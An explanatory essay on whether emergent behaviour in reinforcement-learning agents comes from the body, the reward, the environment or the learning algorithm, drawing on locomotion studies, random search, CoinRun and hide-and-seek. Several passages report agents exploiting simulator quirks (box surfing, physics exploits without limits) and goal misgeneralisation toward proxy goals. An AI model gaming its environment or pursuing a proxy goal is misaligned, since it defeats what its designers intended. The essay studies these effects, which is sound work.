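The body's contribution is easier to see when researchers change the body and keep the reward. In *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues (2020) trained nine types of robot, with two to six legs, using the same algorithm, settings and reward definitions. They did most of the work in simulation, with a check on a real four-legged robot.

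Their reward for walking is

r = r_torso + 0.5r_feet + 0.1r_up.

The first term rewards the torso for moving in the chosen direction, the second rewards the feet for swinging in that direction, and the third rewards a level torso. The first two shrink if the torso spins. Hafner and colleagues added the foot term because it made learning faster and more robust. That term gave the agent some guidance on how to use its legs, but no term rewarded a particular gait.

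With this reward, the six-legged robot reached 0.59 metres per second and a human-like biped reached 1.45 metres per second. The biped with arms learned to swing them to keep its balance, although the reward had no term for arms. A three-legged robot, made by removing half the legs of the six-legged one, reached only 0.01 metres per second. It had learned to stand in fewer than 20 episodes, so it could learn something from rewards of this kind, but its body prevented it from walking forward at a useful speed with this method.

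Hafner and colleagues also replaced the flat feet of two bipeds with passive wheels, like inline skates. The robots learned to skate forwards and backwards, stop and turn after about as much practice as the versions with feet had needed to walk. Calculating the reward now required the position of each wheel, but the formula and the learner's settings stayed the same. The change from walking to skating therefore came from the wheels.

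People had fitted those wheels, so it is unsurprising that a robot rewarded for moving forward learned to skate. The robot still had to learn how to push off and keep a tall body balanced over rolling feet, which the researchers had not specified. Because the experiment used the same algorithm throughout, it can show that the body mattered, but not how much it mattered compared with the algorithm.

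### Starting states, survival bonuses and motors

Many choices about an environment never appear in a video of the finished agent. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) varied several of these choices in standard simulated locomotion tasks. They used one learning algorithm, TD3, ran their experiments with the same ten seeds, and reported the averages.

One choice is the pose in which each episode begins. The standard tasks start the body in almost the same pose every time. Reda and colleagues instead drew the joint angles at random from a chosen share of each joint's full range. The two-legged body Walker2D scored 2,459.3 when trained and tested from the narrow set of poses, but only 60.6 when then tested from poses covering 70% of the joints' range. Policies trained from those broader poses scored 1,255.7 on them.

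The first policy walked competently from its usual start, so watching it there would not reveal that it had learned to walk only from poses close to the one the designers chose. Training on broad starting states made the task harder, and the resulting policies scored lower than the first policy did from its own starting pose. The effect of narrow training also depends on the body. It did no harm to HalfCheetah, a two-legged body that settles into similar positions wherever it starts. On the broadest starting states, HalfCheetah scored 2,117.9 after narrow training and 2,001.5 after broad training.

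Reda and colleagues also found that the size of the survival bonus determined whether Walker2D learned to walk. The bonus is a constant reward for every timestep on which the body has not fallen, regardless of how it moves its legs. They trained the walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then compared the policies without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked by far the best. Without a bonus, training tended to produce a body that fell forward, gaining a little distance before the episode ended. With a bonus of 5, the body balanced without taking a step.

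The rule for ending episodes can also mislead the learner. The simulator stops an episode after 1,000 steps even if the body is running well. If the algorithm treats this like a fall, it learns that no reward follows, although the body could have kept running. Reda and colleagues instead had the algorithm estimate the reward that would have followed. This improved results markedly for the four-legged Ant and for HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often. The improvement therefore depended on how the algorithm handled a time limit set by the environment.

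Reda and colleagues report experiments on joint strength that Farzad Abdolhosseini published in 2019 with a different algorithm, PPO. He multiplied the maximum turning force at the joints by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Stronger joints brought higher scores, and the body failed to walk below a certain strength. Reda and colleagues note that high limits also tend to produce unnatural movement. They suggest starting with strong joints so that the agent can find a way to walk, then gradually weakening them so that it has to move more efficiently.

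How often the policy chose a new action also affected learning. Walker2D learned best with a new action at every step, while the humanoid did best when each action was kept for three or four steps. Reda and colleagues caution that their tasks are fairly simple and that other algorithms might respond differently. Horia Mania and colleagues had found in 2018 that even simple random search was competitive on benchmarks of this kind. The measurements are also mostly scores, which show whether a body moves well but little about its style of movement.

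### Gaits from an energy penalty

Animals change gait as they speed up, and a long-standing explanation is that each gait uses the least energy at its own range of speeds. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether a penalty for energy would produce gaits in a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. Their reward is

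r = −20|vₓ − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04P + 20v*.

The target speed is v* and the turning rate is ω. P is the mechanical power at the joints, which is the sum of each joint's turning force times its speed. The last term is a survival bonus. The formula has no term for which foot should touch the ground when.

The survival bonus is well chosen. A robot that stands still loses 20v* for missing its target speed and gains 20v* for surviving, so it earns zero. A robot that walks straight ahead at the target speed earns 20v* minus the energy penalty. At a target of 0.9 metres per second, any such gait with an energy penalty below 18 earns more than standing still. During training, the robot first learned to stand still using little energy and only later began to move.

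Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, moving one foot after another. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonally opposite feet landing together, and at 1.5 it bounced, with all four feet landing at about the same time. The real robot showed the same gaits as the simulated one.

They also came closer than most to showing that the reward implied these gaits. They programmed each of the three gaits by hand with a conventional controller and measured the energy each gait used per metre. Walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting at medium speeds and bouncing at high speeds, which matches what the policies learned. This doesn't prove that the learned gaits are the best possible, because the comparison covers only three gaits and the conventional controller's leg swings were not chosen to save energy.

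The paper's title attributes the gaits to energy, but in the experiments terrain was also necessary. Without the energy term, the policies produced rapid foot-tapping that would be hard on real motors. With the energy term on flat ground, all 10 training runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. Regular gaits appeared when the researchers added gentle bumps to the simulated ground. They also ended an episode if the body pitched by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. This ruled out any gait with a strong rocking motion and may be one reason the fast policy bounced, though they did not test that.

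Fu and colleagues also tried to train one policy for all speeds with the same kind of reward. It learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at high speeds, where this wastes energy. The reward still favoured bouncing, but the policy did not learn to do it. They solved the problem by having the new policy first imitate the three separate ones, then continue learning from reward. The final robot's smooth gait changes therefore depend on a training sequence that people devised after the simpler approach had failed.

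They also compared the robot with animals using the Froude number, v²/gh, which allows comparison of speeds across bodies of different sizes. Here v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. The robot's values were 0.059 for walking, 0.316 for trotting and 1.110 for bouncing, close to the values of 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 for sheep at the boundaries between gaits. However, the researchers chose the target speeds, which largely determine these numbers. The relevant evidence is which gait appeared at each speed, and three speeds are a small sample.

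### What makes a trot appear

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) took the energy approach further on a newer robot, the Unitree Go2. Their reward has two terms for following the commanded speed and turning rate, and a penalty for mechanical power. They removed the usual terms for how long the feet stay in the air, how many touch the ground and how high they lift. They enforced limits on joint forces, joint speeds and body tilt as constraints outside the reward. The further the robot exceeds a limit, the more reward it loses, as though the episode were more likely to end there.

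They call the resulting trot emergent. To see what the trot depends on, we can compare it with the versions they trained with one ingredient removed or added, generally with 12 seeds each. In the table, cost of transport is the mechanical work the robot does divided by its weight and the distance travelled, so lower is better. The terrain level measures how far the robot progressed through increasingly difficult ground.

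| Version | Cost of transport | Terrain level | Worst rate of limit violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy penalty, limits and terrain map | 0.28 | 3.11 | 0.5% |
| Without the energy penalty | 1.18 | 3.72 | 0.9% |
| Without the limits | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |
| Without the terrain map | Walked too little to measure | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| With added constraints on foot timing | 0.43 | 2.65 | 0.9% |
| Conventional reward with gait terms | 0.64 | 3.0 | 13.3% |

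Without the energy penalty, the robot bounded instead of trotting. Bounding used about four times as much energy but took the robot over harder terrain. But the penalty alone did not produce an efficient gait. With the penalty but without the limits, the policy exploited the simulator and used more energy than any other version measured. When Kordos and colleagues put the limits into the reward as penalties, only one of the three weights they tried produced a stable trot. The trot therefore depended on the limits too, and crediting it to "energy minimisation" leaves them out.

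Kordos and colleagues had good reason to expect this gait. They cite earlier work that had identified trotting as efficient at the speeds they tested, and they used the footfall pattern to check whether the energy term was working. The trot was emergent in the sense that nobody specified the footfalls, but the designers added the energy term to influence the gait and knew which gait they hoped to get.

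Energy may not always favour a trot. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, note that robots trained without a prescribed gait most commonly trot on flat ground. They tested 11 gaits, using linked oscillators to impose the timing between the legs while a policy learned step length, step frequency and posture. Trotting used the least energy in only about a quarter of the combinations of terrain and speed. On nearly flat ground, walks, ambles and paces generally used less energy than trotting. These findings appear to conflict with the results on energy penalties, but the controllers differ enough that both sets of results could hold for the robots tested.

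Bellegarda and Ijspeert also trained a policy that was free to form its own gait, with the same reward and the same sequence of terrains. In most cases, one of the imposed gaits did better on energy, steadiness or other measures. They conclude that gaits which emerge in unconstrained training can be stuck in local optima. That is plausible, and they report that a policy usually settles on one gait when it learns to choose gaits and move its legs at the same time. But the free policy's reward was mainly for following the commanded speed, with some terms for regular movement, so the policy could still have done very well on that reward while using more energy than an imposed gait.

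### Current humanoid robots

Humanoids fall more easily than quadrupeds, and their designers have usually used more reward terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that humanoid reward functions often have more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune. They use fewer than 10 and argue that robust, natural behaviour can emerge from such a reward. Their robots learn to walk over rough ground and recover from pushes in 15 minutes of training on one graphics processor, with thousands of simulated robots practising in parallel.

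Seo and colleagues call the reward terms for following a commanded speed and turning rate the main driver of "emergent locomotion". The other terms reward the robot for lifting its feet to a suitable height and staying up, and penalise unusual poses, crossed feet, feet that aren't parallel, a tilted torso and jerky actions. The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up longer. An episode ends if anything but a foot touches the ground. The researchers also add mirror images of the robot's experience to the training data, which encourages a symmetrical walk.

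This list of reward terms is short by the standards of the field, but it is longer than the five-term formula for Heess and colleagues' 2017 humanoid, and more of it concerns the feet. The projects had different aims, since an ungainly gait does no damage in simulation but can break a real robot. Still, when Seo and colleagues call locomotion emergent, they mean that it arose with help from reward terms for foot height and foot angle, which the 2017 humanoid did not have.

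Other designers specify the gait openly. *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a planner that works out joint movements from a simplified model of the robot, and a reward function that incorporates those movements. In *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025), the reward regulates the upper and lower body to produce a human-like walk, and the policy chooses its stepping frequency only within a set range. In both cases, people supplied the basic pattern of the walk, though the robots may still have to learn a great deal about balance and uneven ground.

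Specifying the gait seems to help more with some movements than with others. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one framework that learned walking, goose-stepping, stair climbing, running and jumping. Motion priors, which reward a policy for moving like a set of reference motions, helped with steady, repetitive gaits, but the researchers recommend weakening or removing them for highly dynamic movements.

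The number of terms in a reward is a poor measure of how much help people supplied, because they can put the same kind of help elsewhere. *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) used a reward based on acceleration to train two simulated humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk. Like the bonus for the A1, the acceleration term is shifted so that a robot standing still earns zero from it. Other terms reward the robot for holding its speed and penalise falls, turning, a tilted trunk, odd upper-body poses and abrupt actions.

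With ordinary settings, only 5 of 10 runs learned to walk within the equivalent of 83 minutes of practice. Bohlinger and Peters then kept the same reward but made the joints follow their target angles more stiffly and added mirrored experience to the training data. With both changes, all four runs learned to walk in 12 to 14 minutes. Either change alone was also enough for every run to succeed. Doubling the learning updates for each step of practice worked too, without either change. Most of these settings had only two runs per robot, so the exact times are uncertain, but changing the robot's joints, its training data or the learning algorithm could each make training succeed with the same reward.

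## Would a different learning algorithm have produced the same behaviour?

Bohlinger and Peters got their humanoids to walk reliably by changing the joints, the training data or the number of learning updates. To find out what the learning algorithm contributes, researchers can replace it entirely while keeping the reward and the environment fixed. More of the credit belongs to the reward and the environment if a very different algorithm produces the same behaviour, and to the original algorithm if the behaviour changes or disappears.

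In the corridor with the loose box, two learners that differed only in their initial Q-values behaved differently. Larger experiments are harder to interpret. A replacement algorithm may fail to reproduce the behaviour only because nobody tuned it well, so a success is usually better evidence than a failure. Two algorithms may also earn the same score with quite different movements.

### Random search on the walking benchmarks

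In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht looked for the simplest algorithm that could solve six standard locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. They used a linear policy instead of a neural network. The force at each joint is a weighted sum of the observations, and the weights form a table M with a row for each joint and a column for each observation.

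All the weights start at zero. In each round, the algorithm draws N random tables δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_N of the same size as M. For each one, it runs an episode with the weights M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν is a small number, and adds up the reward r in each episode. It then changes the weights to

M + (α/N) × the sum over all k of [r(M + νδₖ) − r(M − νδₖ)] δₖ,

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose that adding one random table earns 300 points and subtracting it earns 250. That table then pulls the weights towards itself in proportion to the difference of 50. If subtracting it had earned more, it would have pushed them the other way. The policy-gradient method that trained Heess and colleagues' walker compares the returns that followed individual actions, but random search uses only the total for each episode and never works out which actions helped.

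The basic method is at least 50 years old. Mania and colleagues added three refinements: they divided each update by the spread of the rewards in that round, rescaled each observation by its running average and spread, and ignored the random tables that earned the least reward whether added to the policy's weights or subtracted from them. Without rescaling the observations, they could not train a linear policy for the humanoid.

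They compared their results with two sets of figures from *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017). One was for linear policies trained with a natural policy gradient, which scales each update by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities. The other was for neural networks trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. The table gives the average number of episodes each method needed to reach a set score. The random-search figures are for the best version and settings on each task, averaged over three seeds.

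| Task | Score to reach | Random search, linear policy | Natural gradient, linear policy | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | 1,450 | Not reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2D | 4,390 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | About 130,000 | Unknown |

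Random search needed the fewest episodes on four of the six tasks, and it used little computation. On a machine with 48 processors, it took a median of 21 minutes to reach 6,000 points with the humanoid, or about 16 hours of processor time. Evolution Strategies, a more elaborate form of random search that trains neural networks, had taken 10 minutes on 1,440 processors, or 240 hours of processor time. TRPO took about a day.

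The choice of algorithm still affected how well the bodies moved. After ten million steps of practice on HalfCheetah, random search scored 5,024 and soft actor-critic (SAC) scored about 11,500. After one million steps on Walker2D, random search scored 894 and PPO scored about 3,500. These experiments show that an algorithm can reach a respectable score on the benchmarks without a neural network or a policy gradient, but not that all algorithms learn the same policy.

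Random search took so little computation that Mania and colleagues could repeat the training with 100 seeds per task, when most researchers used fewer than ten. The method succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except Walker2D, where it succeeded only 20% of the time. The three-seed average for Walker2D had made it look much more dependable than it was. The humanoid's gait also varied with the seed. Some hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirling motion. As with Heess and colleagues' humanoid, the reward and the environment did not determine the gait.

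### The reward had to change too

The experiment did not keep the reward strictly fixed. The standard humanoid task has a survival bonus of 5 points per step, so a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points, less a small penalty for effort. With this bonus, random search found policies that stood still. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it only to score the finished policies.

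In the strict version of the test, the behaviour did change, because random search with the original reward produced standing instead of walking. Mania and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's designers probably included the bonus to help policies that choose their actions partly at random. The randomness keeps the body moving, so these policies are less likely to settle into standing still. Mania and colleagues' own policies had no such randomness. If they are right, the designers had already fitted the reward to one family of algorithms, and part of those algorithms' apparent success comes from a reward that suits them.

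Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D with a different algorithm, and it did best with a moderate survival bonus. The best reward for producing a given behaviour can therefore depend on the learning algorithm.

The bonus also makes the scores harder to interpret. Earlier researchers had counted the humanoid task as solved at 2,500 or 5,280 points. A humanoid that stands still passes the first threshold, and one that then falls forward at the end earns more than 5,000, close to the second. Mania and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to 6,000.

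### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Benjamin Recht, one of the three researchers, wrote in a survey later that year, *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), that the MuJoCo tasks are easy, or at least much easier than people had believed. He added that the benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting approximations in the simulator than about learning reasonable ways to walk. If he is right, both the simple and the complicated algorithms succeed because the simulated physics allows movements that would not work on a real body.

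Recht also pointed to controllers that do not learn a policy. In receding horizon control, a program simulates a short stretch of the future, plans the best actions for it, carries out the first one and then plans again. Yuval Tassa, Tom Erez and Emanuel Todorov originally designed these locomotion tasks to test such a planner. According to Recht, its gaits look considerably better than those that popular reinforcement learning methods usually produce. This supports attributing much of the walking to the body and the objective, since a method with no training can also produce it. However, the planner starts with a model of the physics, which the learning algorithms lack, so the two approaches differ in more than whether they learn.

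Recht has strong evidence that the benchmarks are easy but weaker evidence that the policies exploit the simulator, because strange gaits could also come from local optima or from a reward that does not penalise them. Running the same policies in a different simulator or on a real robot would test for simulator exploitation more directly. Fu and colleagues' energy-saving gaits carried over to a real four-legged robot, so exploiting the simulator cannot explain every learned gait.

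Linear policies had already done well on these tasks before random search. Rajeswaran and colleagues kept a policy-gradient method and changed only the policy, replacing the neural network with a linear one. On the humanoid, the linear policy scored 5,873 when it chose actions with some randomness and 6,440 without it, compared with a published 6,482 for a neural network. A slightly richer policy, which passes the observations through fixed, random wave-shaped functions and learns how to weight the results, beat the published network scores on five of the six tasks.

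Results on easy benchmarks are weak evidence about harder tasks, though, and Rajeswaran and colleagues did not claim that linear policies are enough in general. They built a harder version of the walker task in which some episodes began with the body lying on the ground and falling no longer ended an episode. They also changed the reward. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but it could not learn as efficient a gait. A policy with 500 of the wave-shaped functions did best, followed by the conventional neural network. The form of the policy therefore began to matter once the task required more than one skill.

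The same caution applies to Heess and colleagues' hurdle-jumping walker. The six benchmark tasks have no hurdles, and the linear policies used on them received joint positions and speeds, with contact signals on some tasks, but no map of the terrain ahead. A linear policy might be able to run on flat ground but not time a jump. The random-search results are therefore a good reason to doubt that running requires a sophisticated learner, but a weaker reason to doubt that jumping does.

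### What counts as a different algorithm

Replacing an algorithm usually changes several things at once. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared PPO with TRPO. PPO was known for scoring higher, and most researchers credited its main new idea, a clipping rule meant to stop an update from changing an action's probability by more than a set ratio. But the standard PPO code also contained nine other changes that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. Some rescaled the rewards or observations, and others set the network's initial weights or gradually reduced the learning rate.

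Engstrom and colleagues trained Humanoid and Walker2D agents with all 16 combinations of four of these details, using five seeds and the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect, and the agents needed them to reach PPO's highest scores. The researchers then removed the extra details from PPO and added them to TRPO. Adding or removing the details changed the scores significantly more than switching between PPO and TRPO did.

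They also found that PPO's updates regularly exceeded the ratio limit that the clipping rule was supposed to enforce. Someone who had replaced TRPO with PPO, seen a better walk and credited the clipping rule would probably have been wrong. The improvement would still have come from the learner, since the reward and the environment were the same, but from less prominent parts of its code.

One of the nine details makes it harder to separate the learner from the reward, because it limits rewards to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. Two rewards above the upper limit have the same effect on training, even though the designer's formula gives them different values. Two researchers can therefore use the same reward function and still train their agents on different numbers. A careful replacement test has to include a record of what the algorithm does to the reward before learning from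 it.

### Skills before the first success

On the walking benchmarks, a much simpler learner did about as well as the complicated ones. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) describe a case where changing the learner made a large difference. They trained simulated robot arms to put a block in a bin, place a lid on a box and push a peg into a hole, and they trained an agent to reach the end of a spiral maze. For each task, they gave the agent one observation of the finished state, such as the block in the correct bin, but no reward, demonstrations or easier goals to practise on.

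A policy that acted at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of any of the three arm tasks. With the new method, the first success came after an average of 3,197 episodes for the lid, 9,329 for the block and 15,895 for the peg. Before succeeding, the arm learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things that did not obviously help, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over.

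The method, single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, trains two networks that output lists of numbers. One network, φ, takes a state s and an action a, and the other, ψ, takes a possible future state f. Training makes the product φ(s, a)·ψ(f) large when f came later in the same episode and small when f is drawn from elsewhere in the data. The product therefore estimates how likely an action is to lead to a given state. The policy learns to choose actions with a high product, and it always aims for the same difficult goal while collecting experience.

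The agent learned "without rewards" in the sense that it received no reward signal, but the method's objective was still to maximise the probability of being at the goal. Liu and colleagues point out that with a finite set of states this is equivalent to a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. People also chose the goal, the arm and the objects. But they did not reward the intermediate skills, so the order in which the arm learned to reach, push and lift did not come from a reward formula.

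Liu and colleagues then ran the replacement test by giving other algorithms the same single goal. They tried SAC with a reward only near the goal, with and without a technique for learning from failed attempts, SAC with a detailed hand-written reward, and a method that proposes its own intermediate goals. These methods rarely reached the goal, except that the last one solved the spiral maze. The failures show that the goal and the environment do not produce the behaviour with every learning algorithm. They do not show that only one algorithm can solve the tasks, because other researchers had already solved the arm tasks with detailed rewards.

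The method also no longer explored effectively when Liu and colleagues replaced the product of φ and ψ with a single network that took the state, action and goal together. With the original method, agents solved the arm tasks on every seed, but chance affected which strategy they learned. In the block task, one policy pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it across, while another picked it up and gently dropped it.

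Liu and colleagues had expected the method to explore badly and could not explain why it worked. Grace Liu was also part of the group that later proposed an explanation. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, showed mathematically that, under an assumption about how well training aligns the two networks, the policy in effect maximises a reward of its own,

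ψ(s)·ψ(g),

which measures how much the current state s resembles the goal g according to the learned numbers. At the start of training, almost every state looks like the goal, because the network has not yet learned to tell states apart. When the agent visits an area and does not find the goal there, training makes that area look less like the goal, so the agent moves on to places it has not ruled out. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route come to resemble the goal more, and the agent keeps returning to that route.

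Suppose the goal has the numbers (1, 0) and every state in an unexplored room has (0.8, 0.6). Each state in the room then gives the agent an internal reward of 0.8. After several unsuccessful visits, the room's numbers might drift to (0, 1), which lowers the reward to 0 and removes the agent's reason to return, although nobody wrote a penalty for revisiting the room. Bastankhah and colleagues proved that this decline happens in a simplified setting where the goal's numbers stay fixed and the agent explores a region that does not contain the goal.

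They also tested the explanation by changing the numbers directly. When they gave a patch of a simulated maze the same numbers as the goal, the agent went there much more often, and it frequently detoured through the patch even on successful trips. When they gave a whole room the opposite numbers, the agent avoided the room and found another route. These interventions are better evidence than the mathematics alone because they show that the internal reward steers the agent.

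This kind of exploration does not require neural networks. Bastankhah and colleagues built a version that stores a short list of numbers for each state in a lookup table, and it still explored well in a four-room maze and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked disks. When they replaced the lists with a table that holds a separate similarity score for every pair of states, the new version needed about 100 times as many samples. The short lists seem to be the important part, because they make each state's similarities to all the others depend on the same few numbers.

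This conclusion comes from small problems, and the lookup-table version was also given the result of each action in advance. Bastankhah and colleagues accept that neural networks help in larger environments, because ruling out one place also makes nearby places look less promising. Still, the analysis traces the exploration with unusual precision to the way the learner represented states and updated those representations. The people who designed the learner had not designed it to explore in this way.

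### The coin at the end of the level

A replacement test usually compares agents in the environment they trained in. Two agents can behave identically there and differ elsewhere, so the test may miss part of what each has learned. The best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward.

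Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. The bicycle that rode in circles is a different case, because its reward reinforced the unwanted behaviour. The CoinRun reward was correct, and the agents lost reward by running past the coin.

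The share of levels in which an agent gets the coin can be misleading, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later paper, also titled *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have collected more coins only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

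In the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" required the same movements and earned the same reward. The reward and the levels together were enough to predict the agent's route, but not which of the two goals it would learn. A designer who looked only at the reward formula would have expected the agent to seek the coin.

The training levels explain a large part of the result. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour when the coin moved. In those levels, an agent that ran past the coin got no reward, so the two goals were no longer rewarded equally. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Both experiments changed only the positions of the coins, not the reward formula.

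Adding a little variety to the training levels does not always stop agents from relying on location. In a maze where a mouse searches for cheese, Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, then let it appear anywhere within a larger and larger region around that corner. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. By then, heading for the corner did not always lead to the cheese even in training, so the levels alone do not explain why the agents kept doing it.

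The learner's role is clearer when the training levels give no reason to prefer one goal over another. In another maze, the agents earned their reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agents went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had been equally reliable guides in training, so the preference for colour most likely came from the way this network and algorithm learn from images. The researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias. They suggest that a learner tends to pick up goals that are simpler to recognise or that give more frequent feedback.

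Frequent feedback may explain another example, where agents earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When Langosco and colleagues put them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.

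Langosco and colleagues also found a difference between two parts of a single learner. PPO trains a policy alongside a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. In CoinRun, the coin always lay next to a wall at the end of the level, and the critic gave its highest estimates to states beside that wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent kept moving right and passed through it all 114 times it reached it. If the policy had learned the same thing as the critic, the agent should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The policy and the critic had trained on the same levels with the same reward, so neither the levels nor the reward can account for the difference.

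This is close to a replacement test but incomplete, because Langosco and colleagues trained all the agents in these games with PPO. The way each component learned is also only one of several things that might have caused the preference for running right. Measuring the learning algorithm's effect properly would require training agents with very different algorithms on the same levels, with the coin always at the end, and then moving the coin to see which agents went after it.

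## What did the designers of hide-and-seek supply, and what did the agents find?

People decided where every obstacle could go in CoinRun and on the hurdle courses, but in the best-known experiment on emergent behaviour, the agents built obstacles for one another. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to wall themselves in, the seekers learned to climb over the walls, and each team kept finding ways to counter what the other had learned.

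The agents learned through self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. When the hiders improve, the seekers face a harder task, even though nobody has changed the arena. Researchers call this an autocurriculum, a series of tasks that agents set one another. It complicates the question of credit because people wrote the rules, the physics and the objects, but a hider's surroundings also include the seekers, whose behaviour nobody wrote.

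### The rules of the game

Each game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets 1 point if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10 points.

This reward has no term for boxes, ramps or locks. OpenAI, which ran the experiment, says on its project page that the agents had no explicit incentive to interact with objects. This is true of the reward, but the preparation phase still encourages building. Hiders lose nothing by being seen during the first 96 steps, and a wall they finish in that time can protect them for the remaining 144. If the seekers could move from the start, the hiders would have much less time to build.

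The designers also made objects easy to handle. An agent has a simple round body and moves by applying a force to itself. It has one on/off action that attaches it to the nearest object in front of it and another that locks an object in place, so it never has to learn to grip, lift or fasten anything. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Every arena contains ramps and at least three elongated boxes, which make good walls.

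The program gives each agent the positions and velocities of the objects and agents it can see, along with distance readings for its surroundings. Agents therefore do not have to learn to recognise a box from an image. The policy network processes this information object by object, so the order in which the objects are listed does not matter.

### Six stages

Baker and colleagues identify six stages of play. The episode counts in the table are approximate running totals.

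| Stage | Episodes | What the designers supplied | What the agents had to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Movement, sight, walls | How to get out of view, and how to keep a hider in view |
| Building shelters | 25 million | Boxes, grabbing, locks the other team can't undo, preparation time | Which boxes to fetch, how to close the gaps, and how to finish in time |
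| Using ramps | 100 million | Movable ramps, and walls low enough to jump over from a ramp | Bringing a ramp to the shelter, placing it against the wall and climbing over |
| Defending against ramps | 110 million | Ramps that hiders can move and lock | Taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them before building |
| Box surfing | 380 million | A movement force that works off the ground, and boxes that an agent can grab while standing on them | Bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto it and riding it to the shelter |
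| Locking the spare boxes | After box surfing | Locks that work on every box | Locking all the boxes before building, including those the shelter doesn't need |

The rule about locks matters in most of these stages. Seekers cannot unlock the hiders' boxes, so a well-built shelter keeps them out until they learn to go over the wall. Without this rule, seekers could pull a shelter apart, and building one would be worth much less. The rule also lets hiders lock the ramps so that seekers cannot use them for the rest of the game.

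Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent apply its usual movement force even when it isn't touching the ground. A locked ramp cannot move, but an agent can still climb it. A seeker drags an unlocked box to the ramp, walks up the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and applies the movement force, and the box moves with it. The seeker can therefore ride to the shelter and get in over the wall. A person standing on a crate could not do this, because pulling on the crate from on top of it gives no push against the ground.

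In the corridor with the loose box, the reward and the environment determined a single best policy. In hide-and-seek, the best policy also depends on the opponents. Under the same reward formula, moving the ramps wastes the hiders' preparation time against seekers who never use ramps, but is well worth the time against seekers who do. Each time one team learned something, the other team's existing behaviour stopped being a good way to earn reward.

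The finished agents may also show little of what happened during training. Once hiders lock every box, seekers can no longer surf on them, so someone who watched only the last games might never see surfing. The rules may largely determine the final strategies, but the intermediate ones appeared because the two teams learned in a particular order.

### What the researchers did not expect

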